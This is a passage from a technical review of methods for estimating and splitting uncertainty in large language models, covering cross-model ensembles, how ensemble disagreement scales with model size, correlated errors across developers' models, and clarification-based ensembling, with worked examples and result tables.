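The method also helped with larger commercial models. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the total reached 0.70 for GPT-4o, compared with 0.59 for the aleatoric score. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the total reached 0.58, compared with 0.53, which is still close to guessing.

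Hamidieh and colleagues also compared the total with established scores, using Mistral as the reference model. The total averaged 0.72, compared with 0.58 for semantic entropy and 0.64 for the best alternative, which measures how central an answer is among the sampled answers. The total comes first on only four of the eight tasks for which they list every score, although they write that it wins on almost all tasks. On GSM8K, it reached 0.61, while SelfCheckGPT, which checks an answer against further samples from the same model, reached 0.77.

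Sampling one model more often did not raise the aleatoric score to the level of the total score. On TriviaQA, the aleatoric score averaged 0.77 across the five models with 20 answers per question, while the total score averaged 0.89 with one answer from each model. The main overhead of using several models is loading them. Drawing ten answers on one processor took 392 seconds with five models and 244 seconds with one, but running the five models in parallel on five processors took about 78 seconds.

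### When the epistemic score works

On its own, the epistemic score did worse than the aleatoric score on seven of the ten tasks. One reason is that it subtracts the reference model's spread, which is a sign of error. Suppose similarity is again 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, and that on one question all the models guess evenly among the same five answers. Self-similarity and cross-similarity are both 0.2, so the epistemic score is zero and the total is 0.8. On another question, the reference model always gives the right answer, but a quarter of the other models' answers are wrong. The epistemic score and the total are then both 0.25. The epistemic score therefore ranks the right answer as more uncertain than the guess, while the total ranks them correctly.

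The epistemic score is more useful when the reference model answers consistently, because its answers then have little spread to subtract. Among the 5% of answers with the lowest aleatoric scores, wrong answers had higher epistemic scores than right ones.

Hamidieh and colleagues also found that the epistemic score works best when models tend to get the same questions right. For each pair of models, they measured this redundancy by dividing the number of questions both got right by the number at least one got right. For example, if two models each get six questions right, and five of those are the same, their redundancy is 5/7, or 0.71. Across tasks, redundancy had a correlation of 0.72 with the AUROC of the epistemic score.

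The epistemic score separates right answers from wrong ones well when the models succeed on the same questions, because their answers agree when all are right and usually differ from one another when all are wrong. Models that succeed on different questions disagree more, but some of that disagreement counts against right answers. If only the reference model answers correctly, the others give different answers and raise the epistemic score of a right answer.

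The correlation could also reflect how easy the tasks are. If two models each get 95% of the questions right, their redundancy can't be below 0.90. CoQA and translation have high redundancy and the best epistemic scores, but they are also the easiest tasks and the ones with very few errors.

On XSum, the epistemic score's AUROC averaged 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Two good summaries of an article may select different facts, so models can disagree when both are right. The models also succeeded on different articles. Qwen2.5 was by far the most accurate, but its epistemic score had an AUROC of 0.31, meaning its good summaries usually received higher epistemic scores than its bad ones. The total score still had a higher AUROC than the aleatoric score for the three models whose own consistency had been uninformative, but a slightly lower one for Llama and Qwen2.5.

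### Does the similarity score capture meaning?

The method depends on the similarity score, and in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026) found serious faults in the usual ways of computing it. They took correct answers and changed only the key fact, as in "The capital is Paris" and "The capital is Madrid". A general-purpose sentence encoder gave these contradictory pairs a mean similarity of 0.91, because most of the wording was the same. Models that judge whether one text entails another scored short and long versions of the same correct answer too low, with a mean similarity of only 0.29.

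Hoche and colleagues did not test the cross-model method, but Hamidieh and colleagues also use a general-purpose encoder. If theirs behaves similarly, two models that contradict each other would get a total of about 0.09, so the scores can be used to rank answers, but their absolute size means little. Differences in style could also look like disagreement, such as when one developer's model writes a single word and another's writes a paragraph. This matters less for ranking one model's answers if the difference in style is about the same on every question.

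Hamidieh and colleagues tried an entailment model on TriviaQA. The total uncertainty score's average AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86, while the aleatoric score's hardly changed. A better way to compare answers might help further. Hoche and colleagues trained an encoder to recognize whether two answers to a question state the same fact, and it improved existing methods in 120 of 126 settings. But all of those methods sample a single model.

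### Evidence from other studies

Other methods also consult a second model. The 2026 survey *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* describes one by Xue and others that compares the target model's answer with a verifier's. The survey reports that even a weaker verifier can add useful information.

*Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett and Jana, 2026) comes closest to an independent test. One of its baselines checks whether a second model gives the same answer as the first. Compared with semantic entropy over ten samples from the first model, this baseline had a higher AUROC on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge (0.76 against 0.61), and on GSM8K (0.90 against 0.73). Its AUROC was slightly lower on TriviaQA without supporting text (0.79 against 0.80).

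These results support the general idea, but the second model was always at least five percentage points more accurate than the first, so some of the gain must come from asking a better model. The difference in accuracy may also help explain why the GSM8K result is much higher than the 0.65 that Hamidieh and colleagues obtained with models of similar size.

Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, objects to treating such disagreement as a sign of missing knowledge, and cites Hamidieh and colleagues' score as an example. Ali gave 24 models the same 500 multiple-choice questions four times, moving the options to different letters each time. Apart from differences in overall skill, the largest pattern in the models' shared successes and errors followed the letter of the correct answer, not the content of the question. Most of this pattern came from one small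 model, Llama-3.2-1B, which chose "A" in 81% of its replies when the options were in their original order. In an ensemble, the disagreement caused by this habit would look like a gap in knowledge.

The ten main tasks in Hamidieh and colleagues' study ask for free text, so a preference for certain answer letters can't explain their results. In an unplanned analysis, Ali also found that two larger models flagged Qwen2.5-7B's errors better than 100 of its own samples did. Disagreement can therefore help find errors even when its cause is unclear. It can't reveal errors that the models share, and in Ding's data GPT and Claude models sometimes chose the same wrong answers more often than chance.

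## How much of what models do not know does their disagreement reveal?

Disagreement reveals an error only if some members avoid it or make a different one. Suppose five models have learned nothing about Kalai's birthday, and each gives every day of the year the same probability. The disagreement term is zero and the average-entropy term is 5.90 nats, so the split attributes all the uncertainty to the question, although the question is clear. If all five had instead learned the same wrong date with confidence, both terms would be low despite the error.

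The first case seems to occur in practice. Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023), in *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, proposed ensembles of adapters because even five large models often don't fit in memory together. Balabanov and Linander (2024), in *Uncertainty quantification in fine-tuned LLMs using LoRA ensembles*, built one from Mistral-7B. Each of its five members had 3.4 million trained weights of its own, about 0.05% of the size of the shared model. They trained the ensemble on multiple-choice questions about common sense and tested it on science and mathematics questions from MMLU. Many of its wrong answers had high entropy but little disagreement, which means that the members spread their probabilities over the options in much the same way.

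Balabanov and Linander suggest that some aleatoric uncertainty depends on the model's architecture. In their example, a model may understand a question asking for the square root of 123456789 but be unable to work it out. But a perfectly informed model would know the root, so this uncertainty is epistemic even if the average-entropy term includes it. The adapters may also have agreed because they all inherited the same gaps from Mistral's pretraining. The experiment included no independently pretrained models for comparison, so it can't show whether the agreement came from the architecture or the shared pretraining.

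### Visible and invisible uncertainty

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried to measure how much of a model's ignorance an ensemble can reveal. They started from the model's loss, the average of −ln p(y) over the tokens y that actually come next in a text. This is the cross-entropy from the first section. Its entropy part is called the irreducible loss, E, because even a perfect predictor would incur it, since text is partly unpredictable. Its KL divergence, or epistemic part, is called the reducible loss.

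Let L̄ be the members' average loss and L_ens the loss of their combined prediction. Then

L̄ − E = (L̄ − L_ens) + (L_ens − E).

The left side is the members' average reducible loss. The first bracket on the right is the spread, which is how much combining the members improves on the average member. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this part visible. The second bracket is the ensemble's reducible loss, which is invisible because it remains after the members' differences have cancelled out.

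They mainly combine members by averaging the logarithms of their probabilities and rescaling the result to sum to one. Suppose a question has two possible answers, A and B, and only A is right. One member gives A a probability of 0.8 and the other gives it 0.2, so their losses are 0.223 and 1.609 nats, which average 0.916. The combined prediction gives each answer 0.5, for a loss of 0.693 nats, which is 0.223 below the average. Since E is zero here, the members' disagreement reveals 0.223 nats of their ignorance and leaves 0.693 hidden. If both members gave A a probability of 0.2, they would not disagree, and all 1.609 nats would be hidden.

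With this way of combining members, we can calculate the spread without knowing the right answer. For two members q₁ and q₂, it is

−ln Σ √[q₁(y) q₂(y)].

In the example, the square root is 0.4 for each answer, so the sum is 0.8 and −ln 0.8 is 0.223. The disagreement term for the same pair is 0.193 nats. The two measures are nearly equal when predictions are close together, and Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that both measures shrink at similar rates as models grow.

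Ensemble disagreement does not reveal what a model of a given size cannot represent, or errors from training data that all members share. Jain and Bates leave out the first because their proofs assume a model family that contains the truth.

### How the visible share changes with model size

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared 72 sets of public models. In 28 sets, the models differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. Another 27 sets contained reruns or small changes to the training recipe, and 17 contained larger differences, such as between a Qwen2.5 model and a Qwen3 model of similar size. The models had between 7 million and 671 billion parameters, but the largest in the seed comparisons had 9.7 billion. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured their own character-level models at 35 combinations of model size and amount of training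 data. To reduce overlap with the public models' training data, they measured loss on web text collected in August 2026.

In each family, the spread fell approximately as N^−γ, where N is the number of parameters. γ was between 0.12 and 0.20 for the public families and 0.08 for the character-level models. In the public families, a tenfold increase in parameters therefore reduced the spread by 24–37%. The decline was slow partly because members continued to disagree about tokens that are hard to predict.

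The invisible part fell faster, with exponents of 0.24 to 0.33 for the public families and 0.17 for the character-level models. In the public families, a tenfold increase in parameters reduces the invisible part by 43–53%. Larger models therefore disagree less, but their disagreement makes up a larger share of what they still don't know.

This share depends on the irreducible loss, E, which nobody can measure directly. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimated E by fitting curves to the losses of models of different sizes and extrapolating them. Their best estimate was 0.317 nats per byte of text, with a plausible range from 0.260 to 0.334. The upper end is the loss that DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base achieved on the same text, since a perfect predictor would do at least as well.

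The table shows what different values of E imply for the smallest and largest models in Delphi, a public family with three seeds at each size. The shares follow from the published losses and spreads.

| Assumed irreducible loss, nats per byte | Visible share, 447 million parameters | Visible share, 9.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.6% | 3.6% |
| 0.260 | 7.6% | 8.7% |
| 0.317 | 8.9% | 12.6% |
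| 0.334 | 9.3% | 14.4% |

The share grows with model size throughout the plausible range, but it shrinks if E is zero. Zero is unrealistic, since it would mean a perfect predictor could foresee every word of a web page. According to the fits, the trend reverses at an E of about 0.20 for Delphi and between 0.14 and 0.20 for the other public families, all below the plausible range. The direction of the trend is therefore more certain than its magnitude, although the range depends on the assumption that losses follow a particular kind of curve.

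In the seed comparisons, disagreement reveals only 5–15% of what the models don't know, even under the assumption most favorable to ensembles. Extrapolating to a trillion parameters gives 13–33% with the best estimate of E and 10–42% across its plausible range. The highest figures come from the Qwen pairs, whose members differ in more than their seeds. At every size in these projections, disagreement fails to reveal most of what the models don't know.

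Disagreement can show where a model's knowledge is weakest even when it misses most of what the model doesn't know. To test this, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues used a stronger model's predictions as a stand-in for the true distribution and estimated the ensemble members' reducible loss at each point in a text. For the largest models tested in each public family, disagreement explained 27–54% of the variation in this loss, compared with 10–27% for the entropy of a single member. For the character-level models, entropy did better at every size. The test can't detect errors that the members share with the stronger model.

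These are mostly base models continuing web text, so the results may not carry over to chat models answering questions. Much of the loss on web text comes from choices of wording, and the share of missing knowledge that disagreement reveals could be quite different for facts. Reading reducible loss as missing information also assumes that the model is well calibrated. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues checked this by adjusting the predictions of 45 public checkpoints, and a simple correction reduced the loss by less than 0.34% for the larger vocabularies of public models. This partly supports the assumption, but testing a few corrections can't rule out other calibration errors, and further training could introduce new ones.

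### Does disagreement collapse in large models?

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, gives a more pessimistic account of why disagreement falls with size. He starts with ensembles whose members are themselves ensembles. Suppose half of all trained models give a coin a 90% probability of landing heads and the other half give it 10%. The disagreement between individual models is 0.53 bits. If we group the models at random in pairs and compare the pairs' averages, disagreement falls to 0.27 bits, even though no model has learned anything more about the coin. It falls to 0.13 bits with groups of four and close to zero with very large groups, because every large group's average is near 50%.

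The missing disagreement is inside the groups. For the pairs, disagreement is 0.27 bits between groups and 0.27 bits within them, which together make up the original 0.53 bits. Kirsch calls the loss of disagreement between groups "epistemic uncertainty collapse." He suggests that a wide neural network may act like such a group because its layers average over many internal units. Separately trained wide networks would then give similar predictions even where the data don't determine the answer.

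Kirsch tested the idea on image classifiers. As small networks that recognize handwritten digits became wider, disagreement between separately trained copies fell while their accuracy stayed about the same. He also extracted ten smaller networks from one wide network, and they disagreed almost as much as separately trained networks. Attempts to extract ensembles from larger vision models had mixed results. Kirsch acknowledges that these experiments don't prove internal averaging caused the fall in disagreement, and he did not test language models.

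Like Kirsch, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that disagreement falls with size, but the decline they measured is too slow to call a "collapse". Doubling the group size in the coin example halves disagreement, whereas doubling the parameters reduced the spread in the public language models by only 8–13%. The comparison is loose because doubling the parameters less than doubles a network's width. If the trend continued from one billion to one trillion parameters, 25–44% of the spread would remain.

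The two accounts differ more on what the fall implies. Putting models into larger groups removes visible uncertainty but leaves the invisible part unchanged, so the visible share goes to zero. A larger language model can also learn more, which reduces the invisible part. If Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' estimates of E are about right, this second effect is stronger in the models they measured. Internal averaging could still hide some disagreement.

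### How much members can differ

How much disagreement reveals also depends on how the ensemble's members came to differ. The approach that takes the least compute is to add noise to one trained model, for example by switching off some of its units at random, so all members share the same training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not measure this approach, but Hamidieh and colleagues gained less from noisy copies than from models by other developers.

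Another way to save computation is late branching, in which several runs share the first part of their training and then continue separately. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested this with character-level models of up to 170 million parameters. The branches saw the same remaining data in different orders, and the researchers compared their spread with that of two fully independent runs. The share of the spread lost was approximately

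0.857 × (b/T)^0.445,

where b/T is the fraction of training that the runs share. Sharing the first 2.5% loses about 17% of the spread, and sharing half loses 63%. The formula underestimates the loss when the runs share nearly all their training. If they share all of it, they are the same model and the loss is 100%, but the formula gives 86%.

Disagreement between adapters on a shared checkpoint reveals even less. Starting from checkpoints 62.5% of the way through training, pairs of adapters had a quarter to half the spread of full branches from the same point. Making the adapters much larger did not close the gap. The table puts these results on one scale, using the formula for the branched runs and dividing its result by two to four for the adapters.

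| Source of members | Spread, compared with independent runs |
|---|---|
| Adapters on a checkpoint after 62.5% of training | 8–15% |
| Full runs that branch after 62.5% of training | 30% |
| Full runs that branch halfway | 37% |
| Full runs that branch after 2.5% of training | 83% |
| Independent runs with different seeds | 100% |

This would explain why Balabanov and Linander's adapters were unsure in the same way about science questions. However, the measurements come from small models, with one shared starting run at each size, and the adapters in those measurements were trained further on general text instead of a new task. Fine-tuning can itself produce disagreement. When Balabanov and Linander trained their adapters for too long, they became more confident in different answers, and disagreement rose more on wrong answers than on right ones. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also mention work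 by Mühlematter and others that found good diversity in adapter ensembles for classification, though it compared them with fine-tuned models that shared a backbone.

Training ensemble members to disagree reveals little more about what they already didn't know. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues rewarded late branches for differing from the original run, which increased the spread by a factor of 2.3 to 2.7. But the members' average loss rose by 93–106% of the added spread, so most of the new disagreement came from new errors, and the ensemble as a whole barely improved.

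Ensemble members trained separately from different seeds still have the same architecture and training data. The Qwen pairs also differ in both, and their spread at one billion parameters was 7–40% higher than in the families with different seeds. The comparison is rough because the families also differ in how well they predict text. Models from different developers should vary more, but they usually divide text into different tokens, so their next-token predictions are hard to compare.

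### Do different developers' models make different mistakes?

For models from different developers, researchers have instead compared answers to multiple-choice questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers from two public leaderboards, one with 71 models and the other with 349. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on the first leaderboard, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On the second, which had more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

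Models from the same company agreed more often, but only by two to seven percentage points after accounting for the other factors in the analysis. More accurate models also agreed more often. On the first leaderboard, two models of average accuracy from different companies are expected to give the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both err, compared with 74% for two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average. Kim and colleagues also cite work by Goel and others, which used a measure based on answer probabilities and found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

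These percentages leave out how often both models are wrong. Suppose two models each get 30 out of 100 questions wrong, 20 of those questions are the same, and the models give the same wrong answer to 12 of them. They agree on 60% of their joint errors. Someone who checks one model against the other would catch 18 of its 30 errors and miss 12. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) therefore uses a measure that combines how often both models are wrong with how often their errors match. Each model answers every question five times, and the measure is the share of answer pairs that are wrong in the same way, out of all pairs with at least one wrong answer. In the example, with one answer per question, this is 12 out of 40, or 30%.

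Some apparent shared errors are mistakes in the test. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and found 160 questions that every model got wrong. On seven of these, at least 36 models chose the same answer. For six of the seven, the answer key was wrong or more than one option was correct. Such cases were rare, and the key was right for most questions, so they don't account for the overall pattern of shared errors. But when nearly every model chooses the same answer and the key differs, that can be a reason to check the key.

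Chance is also a weak baseline, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. Two models that have had no influence on each other could both give an answer based on a common misconception. The shared error still matters for an ensemble, since disagreement would not reveal it, whatever its cause.

Kim and colleagues' results seem to conflict with Ravanbakhsh and colleagues' finding that the visible share grows with model size, perhaps because the two studies measure different things. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues averaged over all tokens in ordinary text, while Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong. As models improve, they make fewer random errors, and the questions they still get wrong may be the ones with an especially plausible wrong answer. Their errors could then become rarer and more alike, even while disagreement reveals a growing share of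 the missing knowledge elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues also asked 20 models to rate how well résumés fit job descriptions. For two typical models from different companies, the differences between each model's ratings and a person's had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of this correlation could come from the person's ratings, because when one is unusually low, every model appears to overrate that résumé, even if the models' own errors are unrelated.

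It is harder to tell how similar chat models are when they write freely. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) argued that language models give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests. Its best-known example was that their metaphors for time fall into two clusters. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that several kinds of analysis contradicted the two-cluster description. They also objected to the baseline, which was the similarity of responses to unrelated requests. Responses to the same request will look similar by that standard because they are about the same subject. Some extra similarity remained with a stricter baseline, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made responses more diverse.

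## How do clarified questions separate ambiguity from ignorance?

The ensembles described so far put one question to several models. Input clarification ensembling, which Hou and colleagues proposed, puts several versions of a question to one model. It needs only text from that model, and it works in four steps:

1. A clarifying model looks for different readings of the question and writes a clarified version for each. If it finds only one reading, it leaves the question as it is.
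2. The answering model answers each version several times.
3. A language model reduces every reply to a short answer and groups the answers that mean the same.
4. The share of answers in each group gives one distribution per version. These take the place of the models' distributions in the identity, so the entropy of their average again equals a disagreement term plus an average-entropy term.

The two terms exchange roles because the same model, with the same gaps in its knowledge, now gives every answer, and only the reading of the question changes. Disagreement between the answers therefore estimates aleatoric uncertainty. The average-entropy term measures the uncertainty that remains once the question has a single reading, so it estimates epistemic uncertainty.

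Suppose the clarifying model writes three versions of the president question, one each for the United States, France and Brazil. The table shows two ways the model might answer them, and adds the birthday question for comparison. Values are in bits.

| Question and answers | Total uncertainty | Disagreement (aleatoric) | Average entropy (epistemic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| President; the model is certain of all three names | 1.58 | 1.58 | 0 |
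| President; for Brazil, the model splits evenly between two names | 1.92 | 1.58 | 0.33 |
| Birthday; one version, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 on three dates | 1.50 | 0 | 1.50 |

In the first row, the average gives each president a probability of 1/3, which has an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. In the second, the model has 1 bit of uncertainty about one of the three versions, which adds a third of a bit to the epistemic part and leaves the aleatoric part unchanged. The birthday question has only one version, so there can be no disagreement between versions, and all 1.5 bits of its uncertainty count as epistemic. With a model ensemble that had only one member, the same 1.5 bits would count as aleatoric.

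Hou and colleagues handle replies such as "I'm sorry" separately. If the model declines every time it answers one version of a question, they treat the clarification as invalid and drop it. That makes sense for "this country is the United Kingdom", which has no president, but it also removes versions that the model declines because it lacks the knowledge to answer. If the model declines only some of the time, they divide those replies equally among the other answers, which is meant to raise the epistemic term. This fails when there is only one other answer. If a model declines nine times and answers "3 July" once, 3 July gets all the probability and the entropy is zero.

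### How well the method detects ambiguity

Hou and colleagues ran their experiments on GPT-3.5, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. They sampled ten answers per version of each input at temperature 0.5 and tested on two datasets whether the aleatoric score ranks ambiguous inputs above clear ones. The first was 200 questions from AmbigQA, a dataset of real-world factual questions that annotators marked as having one reading or several. They built the second, AmbigInst, themselves. It has 15 ambiguous instructions and ten clear ones, with 364 inputs in all. One ambiguous instruction is to sort a list of actors' names alphabetically, without specifying whether to use first names or surnames.

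The table shows the AUROC of each method.

| Score | AmbigQA | AmbigInst |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement between versions by a GPT model | 0.717 | 0.813 |
| Disagreement between versions by a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | – |
| Disagreement between the dataset's own clarified versions | 0.898 | 0.967 |
| Semantic entropy of the original question | 0.549 | 0.660 |
| The model's stated probability that the input is ambiguous | 0.550 | 0.579 |
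| Average entropy over five sets of worked examples | 0.536 | – |

GPT-4 wrote the clarifications for AmbigQA, using the 16 most similar retrieved questions as examples, and GPT-3.5 wrote those for AmbigInst. Training the Llama model on AmbigQA's training questions took under ten minutes on four processors. Its AUROC is lower than GPT-4's, but with 200 questions the difference could be due to chance. Three other scores based on how often the model repeated its answer to the original question were all below 0.60.

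The last row comes from a low-compute approximation of a deep ensemble. Hou and colleagues put five different sets of worked examples before the question and treated each set as an ensemble member. The question's wording stays the same, so the average-entropy term should measure aleatoric uncertainty, as it does with separately trained models. But it averaged 0.13 for both clear and ambiguous questions. Hou and colleagues conclude that changing the examples doesn't produce a representative sample of the models that are plausible given the training data.

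Another likely reason is that the model settles on one reading. If it always takes "this country" to mean the United States, its answers will vary little however many examples or samples we use. Sampling at a temperature of 0.5 reduces the variation further. Three one-token answers with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 become 0.67, 0.17 and 0.17, and their entropy falls from 1.5 to 1.25 bits. Clarifications make the model answer the question under readings it would otherwise rarely choose, which would explain why they beat every score based on the original question.

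The AmbigInst results probably overstate how well the method works. ChatGPT wrote the ambiguous instructions and their clarifications, and one of ChatGPT's models then looked for the ambiguities in the test. Hou and colleagues also removed inputs to which every clarification gave the same answer, so every remaining input would produce disagreement if the model followed the clarifications. The clear instructions came from a different dataset and included very easy tasks, such as giving the first letter of a word.

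The annotators who wrote AmbigQA's clarifications also decided which questions were ambiguous, so the clarifications contain information about the labels. The 0.898 on AmbigQA is therefore best read as an upper limit for a clarifying model that finds exactly the readings the annotators found. Even with these clarifications, clear questions had an average aleatoric score of 0.53, against 1.52 for ambiguous ones. A question with a single version always scores zero, so some of the clear questions must have had more than one version.

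### Other tests of the method

As a check, Hou and colleagues ran the clarified questions through the whole procedure again. The aleatoric score fell sharply on both datasets, as it should if the first round had removed the ambiguity. But both rounds used the same prompt to generate the clarifications. If the clarifying model does not detect in the first round that "this country is France" leaves the date open, it will probably not detect it in the second round either, and the score will still fall.

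They also considered offering the user a choice of clarified questions. For each ambiguous input, they picked one of the labelled answers as the one the user wanted, and checked whether it appeared among the model's answers. It appeared more often as they added clarifications, and the gain was larger on AmbigInst than on AmbigQA.

A further experiment used total uncertainty to detect wrong answers. On 200 factual questions from Natural Questions, the source of AmbigQA's questions, its AUROC was 0.723, compared with 0.697 for the ensemble of worked examples and 0.638 for semantic entropy. On 200 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, the three scores were almost equal, at 0.897, 0.883 and 0.882. For this test, the other versions of each question were paraphrases, not clarifications. The results support using total uncertainty as a sign of error, but they don't test whether the method divides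 that uncertainty correctly.

One of the mathematics problems turned out to be ambiguous. It describes a holiday on which John spends six hours boating, three swimming and six watching shows, then adds that "this was 30% of the time he spent", and asks how long he spent sightseeing if that took 40% of his time. If "this" means only the shows, the answer is 8 hours. If it means all three activities, the answer is 20 hours. The paraphrases led the model to different answers, and the method attributed the uncertainty to the question.

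### What the clarifications have to get right

The method depends on its clarifications, which must first cover the question's possible readings. Suppose the clarifying model specifies France but not the year, and the answering model then names two French presidents equally often. This adds 1 bit to the entropy of the answers to that clarified question, and the method counts it as missing knowledge even if the model knows when each president served. Hou and colleagues attribute the weaker results on AmbigQA to missed readings. The dataset's creators had warned that many of its ambiguities become apparent only after consulting Wikipedia.

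The clarifications also need plausible weights. If 95% of the people who ask the president question mean the United States and 5% mean France, the aleatoric uncertainty is 0.29 bits. Weighting the two countries equally raises it to 1 bit. Weighting ten countries equally would raise it to 3.32 bits, even if people rarely mean most of them. An assistant that used these inflated scores to decide when to ask for clarification would interrupt users too often.

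A clarification must not supply the missing knowledge either. "This country is France, where Emmanuel Macron has been president since 2017" resolves the ambiguity but also states the answer. The model will repeat it, so its average entropy will fall to zero whether or not it could have named the president beforehand.

Invented readings can cause the opposite problem, making ignorance look like ambiguity. Suppose the clarifying model writes five versions of the birthday question and the answering model guesses ten dates for each. If all 50 guesses are different, the estimated total entropy is log₂ 50 bits and the estimated average entropy per version is log₂ 10 bits. The difference is 2.32 bits, the highest possible disagreement among five versions, even though the model may have drawn its guesses from the same distribution every time. The same small-sample bias affects ensembles of models.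 The method avoids it here only if the clarifying model recognizes that the question is clear.

The last assumption is that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. The question "Will this fair coin land heads?" has one reading, so the method would count its one bit of uncertainty as epistemic. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that their epistemic term departs from the usual definition for this reason, and they mainly defend the aleatoric term. Their experiments never test the epistemic term on its own.

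### Degrees of similarity between answers

Grouping treats two answers as either the same or different. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber and colleagues, 2025) introduces Spectral Uncertainty, which replaces grouping with a graded measure of similarity. The method still uses clarified versions of the question, but it turns each answer into a vector and converts the distance d between two vectors into a similarity with a radial basis function, usually written exp(−γd²). The similarity is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ.

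The similarities of n answers form an n × n matrix. After dividing by n, the matrix has n eigenvalues that are nonnegative and add up to one. Each eigenvalue measures how much of the answers' content lies along one independent direction. The von Neumann entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, is the ordinary entropy of these eigenvalues.

For two answers with similarity s, the matrix has eigenvalues (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. If s is 0.8, the rows are (0.5, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.5), the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.47 bits. The entropy is 1 bit for unrelated answers, whose eigenvalues are both 0.5, and zero for identical answers, whose eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Grouping the answers could only give an entropy of 0 or 1 bit for any of these pairs.

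The split works as before. Total uncertainty is the von Neumann entropy of all the answers pooled together, the epistemic part is the average entropy of the answers to each clarified version of the question, and the aleatoric part is the difference between the two. Walha and colleagues prove that any measure of spread allows such a split if it is concave, meaning here that a mixture of distributions never has less spread than the distributions have on average.

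Their example, "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", could be asking for a team or a player. Suppose the model always answers "New York Yankees" to the team version and "Yogi Berra" to the player version. If the two names have a similarity of zero, the aleatoric part is 1 bit and the epistemic part is zero. But if the encoder gives them a similarity of 0.8 because both are about baseball, the aleatoric part drops to 0.47 bits, although the two readings are as different as before. A graded similarity measure therefore helps only if its scale suits the answers being compared.

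The table compares how well the two methods detect ambiguity. GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarified versions of each input, and each answering model gave ten answers per version.

| Answering model | AmbigQA, grouping | AmbigQA, graded | AmbigInst, grouping | AmbigInst, graded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 14B | 0.635 | 0.692 | 0.717 | 0.864 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.595 | 0.604 | 0.697 | 0.860 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.614 | 0.623 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
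| Qwen3 30B | 0.563 | 0.599 | 0.672 | 0.741 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.653 | 0.648 | 0.705 | 0.762 |

On AmbigQA, the graded measure is ahead for four of the five models, but only by 0.01 for two of them, and the test again used only 200 questions. The gains on AmbigInst are much larger, but Walha and colleagues raised γ from 1 to 100 for that dataset after looking at the distances between the answers. At a distance of 0.4, a γ of 1 gives a similarity of 0.85, whereas a γ of 100 gives practically zero. The higher setting therefore counts only nearly identical answers as similar, which is close to sorting them into groups again. The improvement on AmbigInst may come less from measuring fine degrees of meaning than from better deciding which answers are the same.

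To detect wrong answers, they used total uncertainty and, like Hou and colleagues, replaced the clarifications with paraphrases. On TriviaQA, the graded measure had an AUROC of 0.919 for Phi-4 and 0.848 for Llama 4 Maverick, compared with 0.895 and 0.828 for grouping. On Natural Questions, the two methods performed almost equally well. These tests also leave out the epistemic part.

The graded method is also faster than Hou and colleagues' method. With Phi-4, it took an average of 32 seconds per question, compared with 140 for theirs and 4 for semantic entropy. It used an average of 57 answers per question, while semantic entropy used ten. Giving semantic entropy 57 answers to the original question raised its AUROC for ambiguity only from 0.533 to 0.550, so the graded method's advantage comes from the clarifications, not the extra samples.

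The figure of 57 answers may also explain why detection on AmbigQA remains weak. It implies almost six versions per question, yet annotators consider a large share of AmbigQA's questions clear, so GPT-4o must have found several readings for many of those. Some could be genuine readings that the annotators missed, and others could be distinctions that no user would care about.

The choice of clarifying model may matter too. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (Azizi, 2026) used the same graded split, but its models had 4 to 9 billion parameters and wrote their own clarifications. In an additional check against ambiguity labels, the aleatoric score reached an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.63.

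Azizi's main purpose was to build prediction sets, which are sets of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. That work includes one of the few tests of the epistemic part of uncertainty. The epistemic part predicted when the right answer would be missing from all 50 sampled answers better than total uncertainty did in 15 of 17 combinations of model and dataset, but the average gain in AUROC was only 0.012. Weighting the epistemic part separately when building the sets made no clear difference to their size, which averaged about 2.2 answers either way.

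### Diagnosis from a list of answers

An approach that takes less computation is to leave the question unchanged and look at how the answers differ. Nan, He and colleagues (2025), in *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, asked Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5 each question ten times and kept the questions whose answers varied widely. They then gave each question and its ten answers to a second model, OpenAI's o1-mini, and asked it to attribute the disagreement to an ambiguous question, a gap in knowledge, or both.

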